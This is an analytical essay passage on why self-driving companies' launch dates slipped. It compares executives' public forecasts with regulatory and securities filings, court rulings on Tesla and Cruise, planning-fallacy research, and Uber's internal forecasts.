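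Some people who weren't investors in self-driving companies also relied on the dates. In 2018 opponents of a plan for new rail and bus lines in Nashville argued that self-driving cars would soon make them obsolete. Voters rejected the plan that May. Its cost, more than $5 billion, was probably a bigger reason, but anyone who voted against it because they expected robotaxis in 2019 or 2021 had been misled about the wait.

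## What companies said where a false statement carries a penalty

A regulator can withdraw a self-driving company's permit over a false statement, and shareholders can sue over one, but nobody could have penalised a company for misleading voters in Nashville. If a company describes its technology more cautiously to regulators and shareholders than it does on stage, the difference is the best evidence of overstatement that outsiders are likely to get.

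### Two accounts of Tesla's software

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, including City Streets, a feature that steers the car on ordinary roads. On an earnings call in January 2021, Musk said he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, according to The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved*.

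Six weeks later, on 9 March 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) held a call with Tesla. Officials asked CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, for an engineer's view of Musk's claims that Level 5 would arrive by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes a memo written afterwards by Miguel Acosta, who ran the department's autonomous vehicles branch: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". Acosta also recorded that Tesla was at Level 2, that Musk was extrapolating from rates of improvement, and that Tesla couldn't say whether those rates would bring Level 5 that year. The memo became public in May, after the legal transparency group PlainSite obtained it through a records request.

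The memo is the regulator's summary of the call, so Moore may have put the point more mildly. Musk also promised less than Level 5 on the earnings call, because a car could be more reliable than a human on some roads and still be unable to drive everywhere.

But Tesla was far from either goal. According to the memo, drivers would have to intervene only once every one or two million miles before the system could move to a higher level. *Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ*, a partial transcription of the memo posted online, reports that the 824 vehicles in the test, nearly all driven by employees, had covered just over 153,000 miles in total using City Streets, less than a sixth of the lower figure.

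If drivers were taking over once every 100 miles in March 2021, the software would have had to become 10,000 times as reliable to reach one intervention per million miles by the end of December. Its reliability would have had to double about every 22 days. Software can improve that quickly while its faults are common and easy to find. Keeping up that pace is much harder when a fault appears once in 100,000 miles, because engineers may wait weeks to see it. Someone who extrapolated from the early improvement could sincerely expect to succeed by the deadline and be wrong by years.

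Tesla also had a reason to sound modest to the DMV. California requires companies that test cars at Level 3 or above on public roads to get a permit and report on the tests, but not those that test at Level 2. In late 2020, Tesla told the department that City Streets would remain a Level 2 feature even in its final release.

Still, misleading the DMV is risky. In October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. According to a California State Assembly document, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Tesla's modest account also proved right, because the company did not reach Level 5 in 2021 or in any year since.

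Investors heard "highly confident" while Moore, the head of the software team, would not commit to the date. The difference between their statements doesn't prove that Musk was lying, because he and Moore may have disagreed. But anyone who had known both views in March 2021 should have trusted the forecast much less.

### Aurora's dates and its warnings

Securities filings offer another comparison, because a company's lawyers check them closely. In July 2021 Aurora was promising driverless trucks by the end of 2023. In its risk factors, the part of a filing that lists what could go wrong, Aurora warned that self-driving was an emerging technology, that significant technical challenges remained, and that it might not overcome them in time. Aurora later moved the launch to the end of 2024 and then to April 2025, and kept much the same warnings in its filings.

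Aurora had a good reason to print these warnings whatever it believed about the date, since the safe harbor for forecasts depends partly on such warnings. A company that was certain of launching on time would have used nearly the same words, so the warnings don't show that Aurora privately thought the date was wrong. They also give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether Aurora feared a delay of six months or six years.

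A warning is more informative if a confident company would have left it out. If Aurora had written in 2021 that its trucks could not yet handle roadworks, or that it expected to need another year of testing, investors would have had a specific reason to doubt the 2023 date. General warnings are much more useful for defending a company in court, as they were for Tesla when its shareholders sued.

### How courts sort the statements

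To win a securities fraud case in the United States, investors have to show that a company made a false or misleading statement about something important and that they lost money because of it. They also have to show scienter, the legal term for intent to deceive or extreme recklessness, so an honest mistake is not fraud.

The investors must include specific facts in their complaint that strongly suggest intent, but they usually can't demand the company's internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed. Those documents often contain the best evidence of what executives expected. Unless a former employee, a journalist or a regulator has already revealed that evidence, the case may end before anyone outside the company sees it.

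Judges also distinguish between kinds of statement. A claim about the present, such as "our cars have no safety monitors", can be checked and found false. The safe harbor protects most forecasts. Puffery is a boast that courts consider too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on. An opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, and can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

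The rulings below come from two investor lawsuits, one against Tesla and the other against GM and Cruise.

| Company | Statement | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | The technology would be available "aspirationally by the end of the year" | Protected forecast, and also puffery |
| Tesla | Its self-driving technology was "superhuman" | Puffery |
| Tesla | Its safety "bears out in the statistics" | Specific enough to check, but investors had not shown that it was false |
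| GM | Cruise would offer a "full driverless ride-hail service" | Investors would take this to mean no driver in the car, which was accurate |
| Cruise | Its cars drove with "the human out of the loop" | Plausibly false, but investors had not shown that the speaker knew |
| Cruise | Its cars had reached Level 4 | Plausibly false, and at least two executives plausibly knew or ignored the signs |

### Lamontagne v. Tesla

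The Tesla lawsuit, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, covered people who bought the company's shares between February 2019 and February 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it on 30 September 2024 but allowed the investors to amend their complaint. According to the law firm Goodwin's newsletter *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), she found that the safe harbor covered Musk's timelines because Tesla had given meaningful warnings or because the investors had not shown that he knew the timelines were false.

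The investors argued that Tesla could not use the safe harbor because it had settled an earlier case with the SEC. A company loses the safe harbor for three years after an order that forbids it to break an antifraud rule. Martínez-Olguín held that the settlement concerned a rule on disclosure controls, which was not an antifraud rule, so Tesla kept its protection. Electrek reported that she also found statements about Tesla's aims for the end of the year, and Musk's confidence in them, too vague for an investor to rely on.

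The investors' evidence of intent was indirect. Former employees said people in the Autopilot department knew Musk's claims were "exaggerations", but the judge found this too vague. The investors also pointed to Musk's close involvement in the engineering, but did not identify anything he had learned that contradicted his statements. They noted that he sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares during the period. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the judge did not accept that these sales, or his profit of nearly $34 billion, showed him cashing out at other shareholders' expense.

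The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* on 2 December 2025. The judges found that at least four of the eight disputed timeline statements were clearly opinions. The investors therefore had to give reasons to think that Musk did not honestly believe his dates or had misled people about the basis for them, and they had done neither.

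The investors also relied on Tesla's dealings with the California DMV in late 2020 and March 2021. The appeals judges said these could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had never told the DMV that his timeline was impossible. It had been equivocal and had discussed only City Streets, not all of its driving software.

Newspapers had treated the DMV memo as contradicting Musk, but the judges thought that "extrapolating" was consistent with his forecast. Both readings are reasonable, because the judges were asking whether the investors had shown that the forecast was dishonest, while most readers wanted to know whether it was reliable. If Musk had extrapolated from a few months of rapid progress and believed the result, he was not committing fraud, but his method was poor.

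Tesla had repeatedly warned investors in general terms that development might be slower than planned because the technology was complex and still changing. The judges thought these warnings weakened any inference that Musk intended to deceive investors. They gave little weight to his share sales, because he had sold after the bad news came out and had needed cash to buy Twitter.

The ruling sets no binding precedent. The same panel refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

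By then Tesla was facing another shareholder lawsuit, *Morand v. Tesla*, filed in Texas in August 2025, weeks after the Austin robotaxi pilot opened. It covers people who bought shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, CFO Dive reported. The investors accuse Tesla, Musk and two of the company's finance chiefs of concealing that the vehicles might be dangerous. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla, Elon Musk sued by shareholders over Robotaxi claims* (2025), the first robotaxis had sped, braked suddenly and entered the wrong lane.

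In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss the Texas case, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* lists that motion as the latest step and shows no ruling on it. The Texas investors can point to mistakes that the robotaxi service made in public. But a robotaxi in the wrong lane in June 2025 is weak evidence of what Musk knew in 2023, so they may have the same difficulty showing intent.

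### Cruise and claims about the present

GM's shareholders did better with some of their claims about Cruise, which Judge Shalina Kumar allowed to proceed on 28 March 2025 (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw). The most successful claims concerned what Cruise had said its cars could already do.

Executives had described Cruise's cars as Level 4, meaning that they did all the driving within set limits and could stop safely without help. The investors alleged that remote staff had directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars regularly became stranded in traffic. Kumar reasoned that if the allegations were true, the cars plausibly fell short of Level 4 on both requirements.

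She dismissed most of the investors' claims about the words "fully driverless". The investors alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers supporting each vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, but GM had explained several times that "driverless" meant nobody was in the driver's seat, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote staff. She also dismissed the claims that Cruise had falsely called its cars safer than human drivers, because the investors had given no figures for human drivers for comparison.

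In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, the lawyers Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) argued that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" conveyed essentially the same idea, and that the claim about "Level 4" survived this ruling because judges find technical terms hard to evaluate early in a case. They are partly right, since Kumar left for later the question of whether particular stops had been safe enough. But she gave the two phrases different meanings. "Level 4" has a published definition, so investors could name requirements that the cars had allegedly failed. That makes it more informative than a looser phrase, because it gives other people a way to prove the company wrong.

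The investors also had better evidence of intent than Tesla's shareholders. They alleged that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive for most of the period, and Wayne West, its chief operating officer, received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. Former employees said that Vogt also got a call almost every night about cars that workers had to retrieve. Kumar contrasted this with *Lamontagne*, where investors identified no document that would have shown Musk his claims were wrong. She found no similar evidence against GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, or the other GM executives, so the Level 4 claims against them failed.

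Other statements came closer to giving a launch date. In March 2022 Vogt said that, on the technical side, there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". The investors argued that he and others had falsely presented Cruise as ready to run a driverless business without further research. These claims survived in 2025 only because the defendants had challenged them too late, so Kumar did not decide whether they were strong.

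In February 2026 Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives because Cruise's leaders, not GM's, had made the statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). Claims against Cruise and its former leaders continued. Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* reported around the start of June that the investors had asked to proceed on behalf of all affected shareholders. Kumar has not found that anyone at Cruise committed fraud. In her 2025 ruling she had to assume that the allegations were true, and the investors would still need to prove them.

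Cruise's account of the 2023 crash was riskier still because the company had video of it. Its executives learned within hours that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but Cruise told journalists only that the car had stopped after hitting her. Kumar let the claims over those statements proceed against Vogt and Cruise.

### Tesla's customers and California's marketing case

Forecasts have less protection when a company uses them to sell cars, because the safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits under securities law. The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and with descriptions of what the software could do. California law forbids carmakers from publishing advertisements they should have known were misleading, so the department did not have to prove an intent to deceive. Tesla also risked losing its licences to make and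 sell cars in the state. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla defeats investor lawsuit over Musk's Autopilot marketing* (2024) reported that the case had passed an early stage that year and was proceeding.

Tesla customers have brought a separate lawsuit with claims including fraud, false advertising and negligence. A federal judge in the Northern District of California allowed it to proceed as a class action in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). She paused the case in January 2026 while Tesla appealed, according to Mealey's *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026).

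Part of the false advertising class action against Tesla concerns a statement on its website about its cars' hardware. *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify Self-Driving False Ad Class* (Chiem, 2026) reports Tesla's argument that there is no proof every customer in the class saw the statement. Tesla had long advertised that its cars already contained all the hardware they would need to drive themselves. That is a claim about the present, although nobody can confirm it until the software works. Buyers would have had much less to sue over if Tesla had said only that it expected the cars to drive themselves one day.

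### What a reader can take from the legal risk

A company takes little legal risk by making a bold forecast. A specific claim about the present is riskier, so it is usually better evidence. Someone weighing a promise of driverless cars by December should ask how many miles the cars now drive between interventions, how many trips they make with no employee on board, and whether the company will publish both figures. If the company won't answer, its date deserves less trust, though it may also be keeping the figures from its rivals.

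These rulings may make such evidence scarcer. Pao and colleagues expect companies to describe their technology less precisely, and they note that phrases such as "we believe" helped the software company GitLab defeat a similar lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would replace "our cars are Level 4" with "we believe we are on track", which gives investors far less information.

A company's victory in court also doesn't make its forecast more credible. The appeals judges in the Tesla case found that the investors had not given enough reason to think Musk disbelieved his dates. They did not find that he believed them, and they did not need to decide whether the dates were realistic. When they ruled in December 2025, nearly five years after Musk told investors he was highly confident, the cars Tesla sold to the public still needed a human to supervise them.

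## Sincere optimism inside firms, and how to tell it from salesmanship

An executive can miss a launch date by years and still have believed in it when she announced it. Psychologists have studied this kind of overoptimistic prediction since the 1970s, and they find it even in people who have no investors to persuade.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own project will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. They add up the time each step should take instead of asking how long similar projects took. Kahneman later called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view.

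The inside view produces early dates because a plan usually describes one way for everything to go right. If a project has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of finishing on time, a planner who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong, but the chance that all 20 finish on time is only 36%.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses to predict when they would hand them in. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could.

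| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

On average, the students took about 22 days longer than their best estimate, and half of them missed even their worst-case date. Their slip ratio, the time a project took divided by the time promised, was 1.6. The true figure is higher, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

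The predictions were still good for ranking the students, since those who named later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77). Launch dates may work the same way. A company that names 2025 may well be behind a rival that names 2023, even if both are years too early.

The students might have named early dates to look good, which would be a mild form of salesmanship. To check, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some that the study would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. The predicted time for school assignments was 5.8 days on average, but they took 10.7. The students had been 74% sure of finishing on time, and 37% did.

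The evidence is mixed. A reader's comment on LessWrong's *Planning fallacy* quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimism. Both results can be right, because students who know that a researcher will check their answers are not answering anonymously. A wish to impress may therefore explain part of what looks like honest error, even among people who gain no money from it.

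In another of the 1994 experiments, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go according to plan, 3% about possible obstacles, and 7% about past projects. Reminding students of their own record had little effect on their predictions. They predicted later dates only after also describing how the new assignment could finish at their usual time. The share who finished by their predicted date then rose from 29% to 60%, but the predictions were off by as many days as before, because some were now too late.

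A thesis is a small project compared with a robotaxi, but professionals show the same bias. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies of business students in which groups were even more optimistic than individuals.

### Executives and their plans

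Dan Lovallo and Kahneman applied the planning fallacy to business in *Delusions of Success* (2003). One example was a team that Kahneman joined in the 1970s to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members gave estimates of 18 to 30 months for the work. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years, yet his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

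Lovallo and Kahneman argued that companies make the bias worse. Managers compete for a limited budget, so they present their projects in the best light, and colleagues may treat a pessimist as disloyal. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites two studies of the results. More than 80% of the start-ups in one study missed their market-share targets. In the other, the Rand Corporation examined 44 chemical plants that used new processes and were owned by companies such as 3M and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice the initial estimates to build, and a year after opening about half produced less than 75% of their design capacity.

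The chemical plants are a good comparison for self-driving cars. The companies that built them also built ordinary plants, and forecast those more accurately. They had similar reasons to exaggerate in both cases, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues attributed the difference to experience. Similarly, nobody in 2016 had experience of launching a robotaxi service.

The main criticism of this research is that disappointing results don't prove that the forecasters were biased. In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), J. Richard Harrison and James March showed that a manager who chooses the most promising of several projects will usually be disappointed, even if the forecasts are right on average, because the project that looks best is often one whose forecast happened to be too high. Researchers study the projects that went ahead and rarely see the pessimistic forecasts for the ones that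 didn't. Lovallo and Kahneman accepted that companies tend to pick the projects with the most optimistic forecasts, but this selection makes it harder to tell how much of the error came from the planners' own bias.

### Delusion and deception

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, argues that their forecasters often deliberately understate cost or time to win approval or money, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. With Garbuio and Lovallo, he proposed a way to judge whether misrepresentation or honest error is more likely in a given field. The answer depends on whether forecasters want the same thing as the people who rely on them, and whether they get enough feedback to learn from their errors.

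| | Frequent, clear feedback | Little feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Interests match | Fairly accurate forecasts, as with the weather | Delusion, as with founders who own most of their company |
| Interests conflict | Deception, as with release dates for computer games | Both, as with one-off stadiums and concert halls |

A self-driving start-up in 2016 belonged in the same category as the stadiums, because its managers had never launched such a service and were spending other people's money. The framework therefore predicts very large errors for these companies, but it can't show how much of any one error came from delusion and how much from deception.

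Comparing railways with roads comes closer to separating optimism from salesmanship. Cities often have to compete for limited funds to build a rail line, while road money usually arrives as a block grant. On average, rail projects overran their budgets by about twice as much as road projects. In a study of 234 projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of error in traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But builders also have less practice with rail, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues note, so inexperience may explain some of the gap.

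The Sydney Opera House is a rare case in which someone has estimated how much of a cost overrun came from deliberate understatement and how much from honest error. It opened ten years late in 1973 and cost 102 million Australian dollars, against a published budget of 7 million. The architect's son said that politicians had published about an eighth of the real budget to get the building approved. On his account, honest error then roughly doubled the cost. He had an interest in clearing his father, who took the blame at the time. His method is still sound, but it requires a private forecast to compare with the public one.

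Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this line of research in 2018, calling some of its findings "fake news". They argued that costs rise mainly because projects are complex and their scope changes after approval. They also said that Flyvbjerg's sample was unrepresentative and that he exaggerated overruns by measuring them from the budget at the time of the decision to build instead of the later contract. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018). They agreed that the sample was not representative, as the original study had said, but defended using the early budget because officials had based their decision on it. They also pointed out that some planners had admitted on the record to deliberately underestimating costs.

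Those admissions are stronger evidence of deception than the overruns, since an overrun looks the same whatever caused it. The dispute over where to start measuring also matters for launch dates. Aurora's trucks launched about 16 months later than the company told investors in 2021, but roughly on the date it was giving shortly before the launch. The 2021 date is the relevant one for judging whether those investors were misled.

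### Uber's internal forecasts

Uber's private forecasts are the best documented of any self-driving company's, because the Waymo lawsuit made public its planning documents from 2015 and 2016. One document forecast 13,000 self-driving vehicles in 2019, and four months later the forecast had risen to more than 75,000. Even Waymo had only about 700 vehicles in early 2022. Another forecast had Uber's cars working in 13 cities by 2022. Bares's notes and testimony show that Uber was spending $20 million a month at the time and aiming to run without safety drivers in 2020.

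These figures were internal scenarios that Uber had not announced, but some later accounts treated them as promises. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019) quoted an article that said the company had "declared" them, and concluded that Uber had no faith in its own claims. The dates also differ between accounts. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* put the 75,000 vehicles in 2022, while testimony quoted in Bratic's expert report suggests 2019.

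In that testimony, a lawyer cited the two vehicle figures to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and asked whether a breakthrough between May and September 2016 explained the rise. Meyhofer replied that the results were "highly speculative" and that the analysts had changed their assumptions from one report to the next. He called Rubicon, the model behind the figures, "a set of knobs you turn" and said of its output, "This isn't our roadmap."

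Uber had a strong financial reason to say so in 2017, because it might have to pay Waymo more in damages if its forecasts were taken seriously. Waymo's damages expert, Michael Wagner, based his claim on a slide by Ningjun Qi, a manager at Uber. She had used the Rubicon model to estimate that launching one year sooner would be worth $836 million, and two years sooner $1.69 billion, if Uber reached 13 cities by 2022. Wagner argued that a single stolen secret, a collection of test scenarios, had saved Uber two years and was therefore worth $1.69 billion. Bratic, Uber's expert, valued all the disputed secrets together at no more than $605,000.

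In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California criticized Wagner's method and excluded his testimony, but allowed Waymo to show the jury the slide itself and "try to hold Uber to those sky-high numbers". So the ruling doesn't show that the forecasts were insincere.

As with Bares's notes, the documents from 2016 deserve more weight than what Uber's managers said under oath in 2017. Qi testified that nobody had reviewed her slide and that her analysis was never used to value the deal, which was what Uber needed to show. But two of the three Rubicon presentations that Wagner cited carried a red box warning that the results were highly speculative, and the one from September 2016 included the line "Uncertainty is high; range is wide". Uber's analysts wrote those warnings months before Waymo sued. Bratic had a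 strong reason to pick out the most doubtful passages, so other documents may have sounded more confident.

Uber's private forecasts in 2016 were extraordinarily early, which doesn't fit a company that privately expected a late launch and named an early one in public. But they don't show a settled belief either, because an analyst who expected 13,000 vehicles would have no reason to expect nearly six times as many four months later unless something important had changed. Most likely, Uber had an ambition for 2020 and a model that could forecast almost any number of cars, depending on the assumptions.

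An early date in an internal document may also be salesmanship, aimed at the boss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that any two levels of an organisation can have conflicting interests, as a company and its investors do. Kalanick had ordered 100,000 driverless cars by 2020, and an analyst whose model showed a few hundred would have had to explain why. The $20 million a month is better evidence that Uber's leaders were serious, because the company actually spent it, though they might have spent just as much if they had expected to launch in 2023.

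### Warnings from Uber's engineers

In January 2018 Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, said he hoped to have self-driving cars in service within 18 months. That March, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Five days before the crash, a manager in the self-driving unit had warned its top executives that the software was dangerous, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

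The cars were still driving badly two and a half years later. In September 2020, The Information reported that a manager in the unit had sent Khosrowshahi a 1,500-word email warning that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". After five years and about $2.5 billion, it could not go more than half a mile without a problem. That spending averages about $42 million a month, twice the rate of early 2016.

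Khosrowshahi had already heard doubts from Thuan Pham, Uber's former chief technology officer. Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* (2020) reposted part of the same article, in which Pham said he had periodically raised concerns over the previous two years and urged Khosrowshahi to ask the unit specific questions and judge its progress for himself. Pham had left the company by then and the unit was full of infighting, so both critics may have had grudges. But The Information reported that many people across Uber shared the manager's view.

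These warnings show how a chief executive can remain sincerely optimistic when people below him are not. He hears about progress mostly from managers whose budgets depend on it. Tesla's Autopilot director was similarly more guarded with California's regulator than Musk was with investors. For an outsider, it is more useful to know who had warned the chief executive about his date, and whether he checked, than to know only whether he believed it.

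Uber's investors put up money while doubts were growing. In 2019 Toyota and the parts maker DENSO invested $667 million in the unit and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million, at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), published by Toyota's lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton. If Pham's two years began in the autumn of 2018, he may have voiced some of his concerns before that deal.

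Uber gave up the unit on 7 December 2020, less than three months after the email. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to its shareholders, said that Aurora would take over the unit and that Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora. Martin Peers noted in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business* (The Information) that a seller normally receives money.

Aurora paid Uber in shares. Uber got 26% of the company, or 40% counting the unit's other investors and its staff. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, so the 40% stake was worth $4 billion, which matches the unit's price. But Uber's own $400 million bought part of that stake, which leaves about $3.6 billion for the unit itself, half of what Toyota and SoftBank had thought it was worth.

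Uber also agreed to work with Aurora to launch self-driving vehicles on its network. Uber's leaders evidently still expected the technology to arrive, but no longer expected their own engineers to build it.

### Three honest firms out of twenty

The earlier example of eleven honest teams showed how investors can make an industry's dates too early by funding the optimists. A more realistic version, in which most estimates are close to the truth, shows what determines the size of this effect.

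Suppose 20 firms estimate how long it will take to develop a robotaxi, and the true answer for all of them is eight years. Their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on eight years with a standard deviation of three, so about two-thirds fall between five and eleven years. Investors can't tell which estimates are right, and they fund the three firms with the earliest dates.

In 20 draws from a bell curve, the lowest value is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the centre, the second lowest 1.41 and the third lowest 1.13. Multiplying each by three years and subtracting the result from eight years gives the promised dates.

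| Firm | Standard deviations below the centre | Years below the centre | Years promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1.87 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Second | 1.41 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Third | 1.13 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Average | 1.47 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The three funded firms promise a robotaxi in 3.6 years on average but need eight years, a slip ratio of 2.2. None of the 20 firms lied, but the public heard only from the three that were funded.

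The result depends on how much the firms disagree. With a standard deviation of one year instead of three, the funded firms would promise an average of 6.5 years. It also depends on how strongly investors prefer early dates. If investors picked three firms at random from the 10 with the earliest dates, the average promise would be 5.7 years.

The assumption that every firm needs the same eight years is harder to defend, because some companies are ahead of others. If half of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences in speed, the three firms with the earliest dates would still promise delivery in 3.6 years but would deliver in about 5.8, making them 2.2 years late instead of 4.4. Investors would have some reason to prefer these firms, since they would still deliver sooner than average.

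Engineers who read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations also don't make independent errors. If all 20 firms overlook the same obstacles, all their estimates get shorter. If the average estimate falls from eight years to six, the three earliest firms promise 1.6 years, which reflects both the shared mistake and the selection of the earliest estimates.

This explanation works best for a company's first launch date. Once funded, a firm learns how the work is going, and an honest firm that promised 3.6 years should soon notice that it needs longer. Selection alone can't explain why a company would keep promising a launch within a year or two for most of a decade. Investors who replace the doubters each time, a chief executive who doesn't learn from his own record, or salesmanship could explain it.

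### People with less at stake

If the desire for money and staff caused most of the error, people who didn't need either should have given much more accurate dates. The available comparisons involve different milestones and few forecasters, but they suggest that these people were also often too early, and sometimes too late.

Academic researchers were more cautious than the companies. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the researchers together gave machines an even chance of driving a truck better and more cheaply than people by 2027. That was ten years later than the date Lior Ron gave for Otto's fleets in August 2016. The researchers' date was much closer than Ron's, though it is still a year away and may prove somewhat early, since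 driverless trucks remain rare.

Specialists were more cautious still. At a 2014 symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, about 500 experts answered a straw poll on when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, and about one in ten said never. Waymo began letting teenagers aged 14 and over ride alone in Phoenix in 2025. The comparison is inexact, because the poll was about trust and schoolchildren can be younger than 14, but the experts' answers were not too optimistic.

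Public bets are a stricter test than surveys, because a person who bets pays for being wrong. *Self-driving car bets* (2023) describes the bets of Paul Christiano, its author, an AI safety researcher with no self-driving company to promote. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times, because nearly everyone he asked disagreed, and he lost. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, about three years after his deadline. One bettor doesn't represent the crowd on a public forecasting site, and his opponents were right. Still, his prediction was too early even though he had a financial reason to be accurate.

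Google's self-driving project did not need outside investors for its first decade. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. The project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public eight years later, 22 months after its own 2018 deadline.

The table compares these forecasts with those of companies that had more to sell. Each forecast period runs to the end of the promised year, and any doubt about what would count as a launch is resolved in the forecaster's favor.

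| Forecaster | Forecast made | Months promised | Months taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | September 2012 | 60 | 97 | 1.6 |
| Christiano | Early 2016 | 90 | About 125 | 1.4 |
| GM | November 2017 | 25 | 54 | 2.2 |
| Waymo | Early 2018 | 12 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | 20 | 74 | 3.7 |
| Aurora | July 2021 | 29 | 45 | 1.6 |

Brin's and Christiano's forecasts were each about three years too early, a larger miss than GM's, Waymo's or Aurora's. So sincere error can account for a delay of that size without a fundraising motive. But both men were looking five years or more ahead, and a company that promises a launch within two years should know much more about the remaining work. Slip ratios take that shorter horizon into account, so GM and Tesla look worse by that measure than by months of delay.

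The table also understates how far the companies fell short. GM and Musk had promised large fleets, but the table counts Cruise's first paid driverless rides and Tesla's small Austin pilot, which had monitors on board, as keeping those promises. It omits Ford, whose robotaxi never launched, because there is no number for the last column.

Waymo's ratio of 2.8 is the hardest to blame on outside investors, since the company had none in 2018. But it still had a budget to defend and engineers to recruit, and its managers knew that the work was far from finished. In a March 2017 presentation cited by Bratic, Waymo listed about 20 major obstacles to expanding the service and said it expected many more. The company still promised a launch the following year. The students in the 1994 experiments could similarly recall their late assignments and still predict that the next one would be early.

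The caution of outside experts doesn't prove that incentives misled the companies, either. In the last of those experiments, people who predicted when somebody else would finish a task made the opposite mistake and overestimated the time needed. An academic who watches a carmaker has nothing to sell, but she also doesn't have the engineers' plan in her head, and either difference could make her predict a later date than they do.

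One way to tell sincere optimism from salesmanship is to follow a person whose stake changed. In March 2015, when Chris Urmson led Google's project, he said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure his son wouldn't need one. A year later he was more guarded, suggesting that the technology might take three years in some places and thirty in others. By 2021 he was running Aurora, which needed to raise money, and he promised driverless trucks by the end of 2023.

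Urmson's hopes were more than a year too early in both jobs, so he was probably an optimist before he had shares to sell. At Aurora he also gave investors a single year instead of a range. He may have had better grounds for precision by then, since he was describing trucks on particular motorways after five more years of work. But it would also have been very hard to base a revenue projection on a range of three to thirty years.

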